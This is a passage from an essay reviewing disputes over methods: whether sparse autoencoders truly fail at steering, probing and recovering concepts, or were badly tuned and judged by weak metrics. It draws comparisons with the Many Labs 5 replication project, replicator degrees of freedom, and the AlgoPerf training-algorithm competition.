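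$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} S(f_c, c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(f,\ell) \in Q} S(f, \ell) .$$

An SAE can have a low average steering score across randomly chosen latents and still contain many that steer well, so a poor result and a good one can both be accurate. Suppose an SAE has 131,000 latents, of which 1% steer with a score of 1.0 and the rest with a score of 0.1. A user who asks for the concepts of randomly chosen latents will get an average of 0.109. A researcher who can identify the good latents will find 1,310, more than enough to fill a list of 50.

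This freedom to choose seems to explain much of the gain. When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to find the best latent for a fixed concept, steering didn't improve. Jørgensen and Hansen also matched latents to labelled text by when the latents were active, but they could drop any tag that had no good match, and their scores rose sharply. They also changed the concepts, the training text and the SAEs, so the comparison is loose. Their own ablation gives more direct evidence. When they gave the latents from their pipeline their old Neuronpedia descriptions, those latents still steered better than random latents with Neuronpedia descriptions, so part of the gain came from using better latents, regardless of the label.

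The minimum of 50 posts per tag probably helped too. Jørgensen and Hansen note that it favours popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned. An ordinary version of their matching formula gave poor results at first but later worked well, and they suspect this was because the minimum had gone up from 20 posts to 50.

The comparison with LoRA is the weakest part of the rebuttal, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts and LoRA was never trained on new labels such as "baseball" or "alcohol". Prompting scored higher with the new labels, so LoRA probably would have too, and the difference of means might have. The paper's title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", and the pipeline's scores are well above AxBench's published figures for the weaker baselines. But showing that the pipeline outperforms them would require running those baselines on the same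 labels.

A fair test would evaluate every method on the same concepts, fixed in advance, with the same labelled examples and the same judge. The SAE's supporters could choose latents by any rule, including the output score or a trial run on separate instructions. If they found no suitable latent for a concept, the SAE would get the unsteered model's score for that concept. If bad labels and badly chosen latents caused the low SAE score, the score should rise close to LoRA's. If SAEs lack good directions for most of the concepts people request, it should stay low under any selection rule.

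Xie's *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) provides evidence from outside AxBench that comes close to this design. Xie chose a behaviour first, then looked for latents that were active only when the prompt asked for it. To make a model answer in JSON, a format for structured data, Xie found three latents whose descriptions mention JSON. Steering with them succeeded 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time. Steering with the difference between average activations with and without the instruction succeeded 97.6% of the time, and adding the word "JSON" to the prompt succeeded 67.1% of the time.

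Two latents whose descriptions seemed unrelated to lower case produced lower-case answers 91.1% and 92.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the average difference and 80.0% for a plain instruction. So the descriptions can mislead in both directions, as the rebuttals claim, and prompting is not always the strongest method. Xie reports that SAE latents did better than the average difference on mathematics problems, with a steering strength that faded as the answer went on. The fading mattered because a constant strength often made the model repeat itself.

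In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a latent, what the latent makes the model write, and how the two are connected. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two differed in meaning 70.7% of the time. For example, a latent that is active on words about cats might promote "cute" and "lovely". They report that the agent picks better latents for AxBench than the output score does.

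The 70.7% figure from Liu and colleagues would help explain both sides of the dispute. A description of what activates a latent would usually be wrong about what steering with it does, which fits the low AxBench score. The remaining 29% would still be thousands of latents in a large SAE, more than enough for 50 good pairs. Liu and colleagues used smaller models and SAEs than the rebuttal did, so the proportion may not carry over.

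Selecting latents better raises the SAE's score above 0.165. But prompting still scores higher in the studies that report both SAE steering and prompting on AxBench's scale, and none of the rebuttals shows that SAEs beat a trained baseline on concepts fixed beforehand. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call SAE steering a form of "*controlled damage*" and see its main value in research, where it can confirm what a latent means.

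### Supervision and the weight of insiders

Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, responded in June 2026 with the broader argument that supervision enters SAE research even though the appeal of SAEs is that they need no labels. He argues that when an SAE doesn't find what researchers think it should, they change the setup and train again, which amounts to informal training towards the answer they expected. Some also choose the SAE's training data to suit the task.

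Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline uses Stack Exchange labels, and they openly call it supervised. They see this as an advantage, since it could work on images or brain recordings that a language model can't easily describe. But once a researcher has labelled posts about baseball, the natural comparison is a direction trained on those same posts. Potts estimates that retraining the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost more than $200,000 in computing alone, while a supervised direction costs almost nothing. This argument matters mainly for models that don't have SAEs yet, since researchers can download the Gemma Scope ones.

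Potts also thinks the field handled the evidence badly. In August 2024 he warned that researchers were settling on SAEs too early, with no record of successes to justify it. By his account, most negative results had little effect until influential insiders began to voice doubts, and then opinion turned too far against SAEs. Potts develops rival methods, so he has a stake in this, though he concedes that those methods can find patterns even in random networks.

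The record supports him only in part. Google DeepMind's team cited AxBench among its reasons for giving SAE research lower priority, so at least one group of insiders took an outside result seriously. But it is reasonable to give insiders' failures more weight, because poor execution is less likely to explain them. The rebuttals to AxBench also identified real faults in the choice of latents.

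## Tests with known answers and random controls

Disputes about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are hard to settle because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, or which settings an SAE needs to find them. Researchers can remove both uncertainties by training the SAE on synthetic activations built from known directions, then comparing its latents with those directions. The known directions are a planted signal, like the pulses that Weber's critics used. Researchers also know how many directions there are and how many are active on average, so they can set the number of latents and the L0 correctly. If the SAE still fails, its defenders can't blame either setting.

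On a real model, where the right answer is unknown, researchers can use a random control instead. They replace a trained part with random values, repeat the analysis and see how much of the score remains.

### When L0 is too low

The best-supported reply that blames SAE failures on a hyperparameter concerns L0. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a sparser description (lower L0) and a more accurate one (higher L0). *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026; first released in August 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that SAEs learn the wrong directions at any other value.

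Their smallest example has five directions at right angles to one another. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the correct L0 is 2. The first tends to be active alongside each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct answer, so that a bad starting point couldn't explain any errors. Training moved the SAE away from that answer, and the latents for the other four directions each took on some of the first direction.

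Reversing the correlation, so that the first direction tended to be absent when the others were present, gave the four latents a negative component of the first direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative component of the Harry Potter direction, just because texts about one rarely mention the other.

A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be two of the directions, each of length 1. Suppose the low L0 stops the latent for $f_0$ from being active at the same time as the latent for $f_1$, and the SAE's constant term already supplies the average amount of $f_0$. Let $p$ be the fraction of all inputs that contain $f_0$, and $q$ the fraction of inputs with $f_1$ that also contain $f_0$. Tilting the latent for $f_1$ towards $f_0$ by a small angle $\theta$ then lowers the average squared error on inputs with $f_1$ by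 about

$$2\theta\,(q - p) .$$

If the two directions tend to occur together, $q$ is larger than $p$ and a tilt towards $f_0$ reduces the error, while a tilt away from $f_0$ reduces it if they tend not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, below the correct L0, the correct SAE is not even a local minimum of the expected reconstruction error, so training moves away from it regardless of the starting point.

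They also trained SAEs on 50 directions with a correct L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct. Starting with an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 during training gave the correct directions, while starting at 2 and raising it to 11 left many of them wrong.

Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct SAE would look worse.

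Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest a different check. Latents that have absorbed the same direction point in more similar directions than they should, so the team averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert .$$

On the 50 synthetic directions, this average was lowest at the correct L0. On two small language models, Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (one billion), it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes built from a few latents also did best when L0 was around 200. In a quick search of Neuronpedia, the researchers found that L0 values below 100 are very common, even for large models. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

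The check is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one, as the researchers acknowledge, because the curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range. A single L0 may not suit every latent, since at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

This reply identifies a setting, explains the damage it should do and gives critics a way to detect it. But it doesn't show that SAEs with a better L0 would beat ordinary probes, because the probing curves compare SAEs only with one another. Kantamneni and colleagues, who built the benchmark behind those curves, had already favoured a high L0 and still found no benefit from SAE probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 helps explain the disappointing steering results in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen's later experiments count against this, since changing L0 made little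 difference to how well their latents steered.

### Correct settings and wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set L0 correctly and made the rest of the problem harder. They built 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE a matching 3,200 latents and L0 of 20.

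They tested four designs that differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Matryoshka, here a version of BatchTopK, trains smaller groups of latents nested inside larger ones. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

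| Design | Directions recovered, all equally common | Directions recovered, some much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK's 0.1% is three of 3,200 directions. Yet the three failing designs explained about 67% of the variance in activations, which many researchers would accept as a reasonable reconstruction.

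The harder test imitated the uneven frequencies in real models. The most common directions were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but they recovered almost only the most common directions. If each design had recovered directions strictly in order of frequency, TopK would have found those active on about 0.09% of inputs or more, and the others only those active on about 3% or more.

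TopK's 99.9% shows that an SAE could solve the easier problem, so the other three results can't be due to impossible data, a wrong L0 or too few latents. They also aren't evidence against recovering directions with SAEs in general. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying its limit on active latents across a batch instead of to each input, so the large gap between them more likely reflects a fault in BatchTopK's design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. A defender of BatchTopK could test this by gradually tightening the limit, or could look for a better learning rate, since matching L0 and the number of latents doesn't guarantee that the other settings were good.

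The experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used BatchTopK, which recovered all 50 directions. Those directions were at right angles to one another in a 100-dimensional space. The correct L0 was enough to recover them but not to recover 3,200 overlapping directions, so correcting L0 alone may not fix SAEs trained on language models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* narrowed its claims between versions. An earlier version said SAEs recovered only 9% of true features. It reported TopK's success in an appendix and called it an artefact of the simplified data, on the grounds that partly random TopK SAEs scored about as well as trained ones on a real model. That inference is weak, because the scores would also be similar if the metrics couldn't distinguish good latents from bad ones. The version listed for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, limits the claim to "three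 out of four" designs.

### How far synthetic data stands for real models

The directions in these experiments were active independently, whereas concepts in language are related. Korznikov and colleagues argue that SAEs that fail on this simpler data are unlikely to do better with realistic correlations. Researchers can check this with *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger synthetic test that includes correlations and a hierarchy of concepts.

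Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it. They measured the average, over the true directions, of the cosine similarity with the closest latent:

| Design | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

TopK again did best by a wide margin. Allowing more active latents helped every design, as we'd expect from the L0 argument if 20 was too few, but none of the other three reached TopK's score at the lower setting.

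Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound. It assumes that activations are sums of a few concept directions, which is the assumption behind SAEs, so a design that fails there has "little hope on real LLMs". On this view, a design that succeeds there may still fail on language models. Some concepts in real models don't fit the assumption. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* cites work by Engels and colleagues showing that models arrange certain concepts in a circle rather than along a line.

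The lower-bound argument works only if the synthetic data is easier than the real data in every way that matters, and Korznikov and colleagues' data may not be. Suppose 20 random directions of equal strength are active in 100 dimensions. Because the directions overlap, about 40 of the inactive ones will match the activation vector better than a typical active one. The same calculation for the smaller Gemma 2, with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active directions out of 73,728, gives only about five. A defender could therefore say that the test was unrealistically crowded and propose repeating it with more dimensions. This objection would be fair because critics can remove that difference between the synthetic and real data.

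Some evidence suggests that results on synthetic data carry over to real models. SynthSAEBench reproduces several problems that researchers had found in language models, including poor probing results and good reconstruction despite bad latents. The L0 experiments also led to the prediction that latents on real models would become more alike when L0 was too low, which held on both models. Synthetic data is therefore useful for finding faults in a design, but it is weaker evidence about how many of a real model's concepts an SAE has found.

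### Partly frozen autoencoders

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues turned to random controls. They trained SAEs normally, apart from one part that they set at random and held in place:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction, and the SAE learns only when to activate it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
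- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns its threshold and direction.

If the standard metrics show that an SAE has learned a model's concepts, a trained SAE should easily beat these controls. The table gives scores, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on the smaller Gemma 2.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
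|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

For another metric, one language model described each latent, and a second used the description to predict which texts would activate that latent. These predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 87% for the soft-frozen one.

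According to the abstract, the controls match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each control figure comes from whichever control did best on that metric, and no single control matched the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder fell 0.17 behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder fell 0.13 behind when the probe could use five latents. Choosing the best of three controls for each metric favours the controls, just as extra tuning trials favour a method.

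The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests, because its encoder is free to learn and its latents can move partway toward a concept. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction $r$ is almost at right angles to any given concept direction $f$. The latent can move to roughly $0.8r + 0.6f$ without breaking the rule, which gives it a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is essentially no chance of any latent being free to point exactly along a given concept, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still be easy to describe and useful for editing.

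The frozen decoder and frozen encoder are cleaner controls. Both explained much less variance than the soft-frozen SAE and did worse on causal editing, but they did slightly better when the probe could use five latents. Only about 30% of latents in the frozen-encoder SAE had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate, yet its probing score was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with almost any topic by chance. An SAE can therefore pass this probing test without learning the topic as a separate concept.

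A weakness of the causal-editing test is that an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The test measures whether an edit to a statement such as "Paris is in France" can replace the country while leaving other facts about Paris unchanged. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets about zero on the first part and nearly one on the second.

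On Llama 3, one JumpReLU control explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, so it had apparently learned nothing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. With a gap that small, the test can barely distinguish a working SAE from a broken one on that model.

### Bad autoencoders or weak metrics

When a control scores nearly as well as a trained SAE, the SAE may have learned little about the model's concepts, or it may have learned a lot that the metric doesn't detect. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

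An earlier version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* said the causal-editing result undermined claims that SAEs can discover causally meaningful features. The later abstract concludes only that current metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, which the evidence supports much better.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found further evidence that the metrics are weak. They compared SAEs trained on five million to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even with five million tokens, reconstruction and probing scores were close to those of the full-data SAEs, and the scores for descriptions sometimes fell with more data. But the latents were very different. For BatchTopK SAEs on the smaller Gemma 2, only 2% of latents closely matched one in the full-data SAE after five million tokens, and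 29% did after 50 million.

A match with the full-data SAE doesn't prove that a latent is right, because that SAE isn't ground truth. Latents also depend on the random seed, so even a second full-data SAE would not match the first completely. Still, replacing most of an SAE's latents can evidently have little effect on its probing score.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to test the metrics directly. It uses 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs and seven values of L0. It adds three deliberately spoiled SAEs (two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions) and a perfect SAE built from the true directions and activations. A trustworthy metric should rank the perfect SAE first, the spoiled ones last, and the trained SAEs in between, roughly by how well they recovered the ground truth.

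Weak metrics are a problem for both sides of an argument about implementation. Critics who report that an SAE failed usually cite its reconstruction error as evidence that it was properly trained, and defenders who offer a better SAE do the same. But the synthetic experiments show that an SAE can have a respectable score while recovering almost none of the right directions. Practical comparisons with ordinary probes are less affected, because they don't depend on whether the latents are correct.

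### Language models with random weights

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They also replaced a trained model's word vectors with random noise, generated afresh each time a word appeared, so that repeats of a word had unrelated vectors.

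They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent, then tried to tell from the description which highlighted words had activated it. The scores were similar for trained and random models and much lower for the noise. Reconstruction scores showed broadly the same pattern.

Other interpretability researchers accepted these numbers but blamed the automated explanation pipeline. In a random model, many latents respond to a single token. A short description such as "the word 'file'" is enough to predict when such a latent activates, so it gets a high score. A latent for a more abstract idea is harder to describe, so it may score no better even if it reveals more about the model. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 in a small model with random weights. The model had many single-word latents, but the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for most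 of the others.

Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. For each latent, they calculated how widely its activation was spread across different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to only one token has $H = 0$. In trained models, $H$ rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. The SAEs had therefore learned different kinds of latents from the two kinds of model, and the standard scores missed the difference. A more direct test of the reply would compare description scores only for latents with a similar $H$. If the pipeline is at fault, trained models should then pull ahead.

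The latents an SAE finds in a random model may still describe its activations correctly. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most of the entries in $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same few nonzero coefficients but new directions. A random network can therefore pass on structure that was already in the text, and an SAE can find it. The control does show that a latent people can understand need not reflect something the model learned.

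Heap and colleagues later changed the title of their paper from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, placing the blame on the metrics. The new version, listed for ICLR 2026, recommends routine random controls and measures of how abstract a latent is. Critics and defenders are now fairly close on this point.

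### Causal methods and dormant pathways

Some interpretability methods look for the direction that carries a concept by changing activations and watching the output. In one common version, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the concept. If $x$ is an activation from one prompt, $s$ is the matching activation from the other and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the researcher replaces $x$ with

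$$x' = x + (v \cdot s - v \cdot x)\,v .$$

This copies only the part of $s$ that lies along $v$. If the output changes as though the concept had changed, that is some evidence that $v$ represents the concept. A program can search for the $v$ that produces this effect most reliably.

The search can succeed by chance because a large network has so many directions to try. Researchers therefore also run it on networks with random weights, and test the directions they find on new examples. Directions found in random networks generally fail this test. These checks have limits, since Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that very powerful non-linear versions of the search can find arbitrary structure in a network.

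*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described a problem that can occur even when the network is trained and the search works perfectly. For example, an activation might contain two numbers. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but the output would change if it became 1. Neither number alone explains how the model uses the concept.

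If $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and we copy from an example with the concept, $s = (1, 0)$, into one without it, $x = (-1, 0)$, the formula gives $x' = (0, 1)$. The second number has become 1, so the output changes as if the concept had been switched on. The intervention worked by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and no ordinary input would produce the activation $(0, 1)$.

Makelov and colleagues look at what further evidence would show that a direction is faithful to the model, and don't conclude that the method is useless. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses two safeguards. Following their advice, it makes its changes in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, where dormant pathways should be less of a problem. It also chooses directions that vary independently of one another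 instead of those with the largest effect on the output. The two-number example would fail this independence test because the amount along $v$ always equals the amount along the perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom later created AxBench, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the direction exists in the trained network and that changing it changes the output. Makelov and colleagues agree that it changes the output. The two sides disagree about whether a pathway that normal inputs never activate should count as part of the explanation of the model's behaviour.

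Better code or more tuning can't resolve that disagreement, because neither side says the other ran the experiment badly. The answer depends on the researcher's goal. A dormant pathway is enough for controlling the output if it works reliably on new prompts, but explaining how the model normally produces its answers requires evidence that the pathway is active when nobody intervenes, which it never is in the two-number example.

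## Trials whose rules are fixed in advance

People who look for faults in a test after seeing a result they dislike will nearly always find some. Defenders and critics of a method can avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a competent test. Psychologists have argued since about 2011 over whether failed replications were badly run, so they have tried this on a large scale.

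### Ten failed replications, run again

In 2015, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported on its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. It replicated 36 of the 97 that had originally found an effect. In 11 cases, the original authors raised concerns about the new design, and the replicators went ahead without resolving them. Only one of those 11 replications succeeded, and critics said the unresolved concerns were a likely reason.

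In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested that explanation. Before collecting any data, they rewrote the protocols for ten of the 11 studies to address the objections and sent them to expert reviewers, often the original authors. They ran both the old and the revised protocols, with 13,955 participants at 59 sites. The typical study involved six or seven laboratories and about 1,280 participants, compared with 76 in the typical original.

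They measured each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and a negative number means the effect went the wrong way. The table shows three of the studies and the median of all ten.

| Original finding | Main change to the protocol | Original | Old protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are readier to reconcile after a conflict if their psychological needs are restored | A story that participants could relate to more easily | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
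| People make more generous offers to happy negotiating partners than to angry ones | No participants who had studied psychology or economics | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Implicit and explicit racial attitudes match less closely when people are told to respond without bias | Americans tested in English instead of Italians tested in Italian | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| Median of all ten | | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

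On average, the revised protocols raised the correlation by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the analysis, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The confidence intervals reached no higher than 0.05, so faulty protocols could explain only a small part of the drop from 0.37.

The reconciliation study best supports the defenders because its revised protocol did significantly better than the old one. But with ten comparisons, there is about a one in nine chance of getting a difference that significant by chance alone, and the effect was only a third of its original size. In the study of racial attitudes, the experts' changes made the result significantly worse.

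The experiment doesn't show that expertise is useless, because no protocol can produce an effect that doesn't exist, however good the advice. The old protocols were also careful. The replicators had used the original materials and asked the original authors for comments, so the result is weaker evidence about a machine-learning critic who downloads a method and runs it once with the default settings. Small faults can also matter more in code, as when a few lines of ROME's code determined whether the edited model still worked.

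### The replicator's free choices

In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue that replicators have a motive to find no effect, because a failed replication of a famous result attracts more attention than a successful one. Replicators also make many choices about design and analysis, some of which can hide a real effect.

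Their example is a dispute over a 2011 paper in which Bryan and others reported that people who answered survey questions about "being a voter" were more likely to vote than people who answered questions about "voting". Gerber and colleagues found no such effect in a sample more than 14 times as large. But Bryan's theory was that people want to be voters when the election feels important, and Gerber's team had run its survey before primary elections, fewer than a tenth of which were competitive enough to attract much public attention. The team tried again before four higher-profile elections and again reported no effect.

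Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from the second attempt. Gerber's main statistical model had included 120 background variables, many of them records of past voting that overlapped heavily. The software dropped 25 because it couldn't separate them from the rest. In a model without background variables, people surveyed the day before the election were 5.8 percentage points more likely to vote if their questions used the noun.

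Bryan and colleagues used a specification curve to avoid replacing one debatable analysis with another. They ran all 270 analyses they considered reasonable and found a statistically significant effect in 137. They then shuffled the labels showing which participants had received which wording, so that any remaining effect was due to chance, and reran all 270 analyses. Only 3.1% of 10,000 shuffles produced 137 or more significant results. When they added 930 analyses that reflected Gerber's choices, the figure was 3.4%.

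This makes it hard to treat Gerber's second study as strong evidence against the effect, but the case that the effect is real is weaker. Bryan and colleagues were defending their own finding, as they acknowledge, and they decided which analyses were reasonable after the data existed. They also used one-sided tests, which detect an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would double the p-value of the simple comparison from 0.036 to 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their most striking result is that 216 of 218 analyses were significant among people surveyed one or two days before the election, but they chose those two days because a search of the same data had found the effect there.

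Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before running the study, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a replicator can preregister an excessively strict threshold or a long list of overlapping variables. In machine learning, a critic could preregister a range of learning rates that suits only the baseline. Bryan and colleagues suggest that replicators agree on the analysis with the original authors and put any disputed choices into a specification curve.

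*Many Labs 5* came close to that arrangement, since original authors or other experts reviewed the plans before anyone collected data. It is the best available answer to the argument about free choices. Replicators can hide an effect, but in ten studies whose original authors had objected to the replication's design, meeting those objections recovered very little of the effect.

### How AlgoPerf fixes the tuning

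In AlgoPerf, a competition for optimizers and other training algorithms, each method's supporters supply their own code and settings, and the organisers run every entry under the same rules. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams, in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*.

The competition had eight main tasks, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. For each task, the organisers fixed the data, the network, the hardware, a target score and a time limit. An entry's result was the time it took to reach the target. Entrants controlled how the algorithm updated the network's parameters, how it chose training examples and the batch size.

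In the main contest, each entrant also submitted a search space, which had to be the same for all eight tasks. The organisers drew five settings from it, trained the network with each and kept the fastest time. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and took the median. If $T_{s,j}$ is the time that trial $j$ took in repetition $s$, or infinity if it missed the target, the result for a task was

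$$\operatorname*{median}_{s=1,\dots,5}\ \min_{j=1,\dots,5} T_{s,j}.$$

An entry had to reach the target in at least three of the five repetitions. Entrants who didn't want to rely on a random draw could list five settings instead. A second contest allowed no outside tuning, so any time an algorithm spent trying different settings counted toward its measured time.

These rules leave losing entrants with few excuses, because they wrote the code, chose the search space and had the same number of trials as every rival. They can still say that five trials were too few, but they knew the number before entering.

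The repetitions also made the results depend less on luck. On one image-classification task, the organisers' baseline and two of the entries reached the target at least once but not in three repetitions. With a single repetition, any of them might have passed. To discourage entrants from tailoring their algorithms to the eight tasks, the organisers also tested the algorithms on variants created only after the entries were final.

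Distributed Shampoo, a version of the matrix-based optimizer Shampoo, won the main contest. On average it trained about 28% faster than the baseline, a tuned version of NAdamW, which is a relative of AdamW. In the contest without outside tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW trained about 8% faster than that contest's baseline, and every other entry did worse than the baseline. The entrants had chosen the settings themselves, so nobody could blame those losses on a hostile critic's tuning.

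Certainty of this kind takes a lot of computing and engineering. The organisers' 4,270 training runs took about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines, or almost 400,000 GPU-hours. They also had to build every task in two software frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, and make the versions match. The frameworks had different defaults for details such as the initial weights, and one could be up to 60% slower than the other until the organisers adopted newer features. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest three repetitions instead of five in future, which would cut the computing by 40%.

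### A fair contest between imperfect entries

Even so, Kasimbeg and colleagues write that a competition can measure only specific implementations, "not the abstract algorithmic ideas they express". That distinction mattered a great deal in a second round, which had 13 entries and no outside tuning. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) examined the code behind several of the results.

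An entry for AdEMAMix, which extends AdamW with a slow-moving average of past gradients, came second. The entry phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. The average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. Someone who read only the leaderboard would have wrongly credited the second-place result to AdEMAMix's change to AdamW.

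Muon had two entries, one in each framework, with very different scores. An entry scores 1 if it is the fastest on every task and 0 if it never reaches a target in time. To find out why the two differed, the organisers mixed their code and settings:

| Code | Settings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JAX | From the JAX entry | 0.285 |
| PyTorch, every GPU repeats the same calculation | From the JAX entry | 0.297 |
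| PyTorch, GPUs share the calculation | From the JAX entry | 0.314 |
| PyTorch, every GPU repeats the same calculation | From the PyTorch entry | 0.383 |
| PyTorch, GPUs share the calculation | From the PyTorch entry | 0.423 |

Better settings added 0.086 or 0.109, depending on the code. Sharing the calculation added 0.017 or 0.040, depending on the settings. So blaming the implementation would have been correct for the JAX entry, even though the contest was fair.

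The rules can also hinder a good implementation. Schedule-Free AdamW computes gradients at one set of weights but tests the network with another, a running average. Some networks also store statistics about their activations, and the original entry collected these at the wrong set of weights. For the second round, the organisers gave entrants more control over this step. The corrected entry won that round. It trained much more stably on the image task that had caused trouble, though it still missed the target there.

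The tuning rule determines what a comparison measures. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW and measured speed relative to the time limit, extrapolating some of the runs that had missed the target. NAdamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93 when one setting was used for all nine tasks. When each task could have its own setting, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. This evidence favors NAdamW for users who can't tune for each task and Muon for those who can.

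### Agreed rules for interpretability

Shared benchmarks exist for interpretability, such as SAEBench and MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark). They give everyone the same tasks and metrics, but researchers can still disagree about who should tune each method and how much. Two of the replies to AxBench, for example, compare new SAE scores with previously published scores for the other methods. AlgoPerf avoids this because its organisers run every entry themselves, including the baseline.

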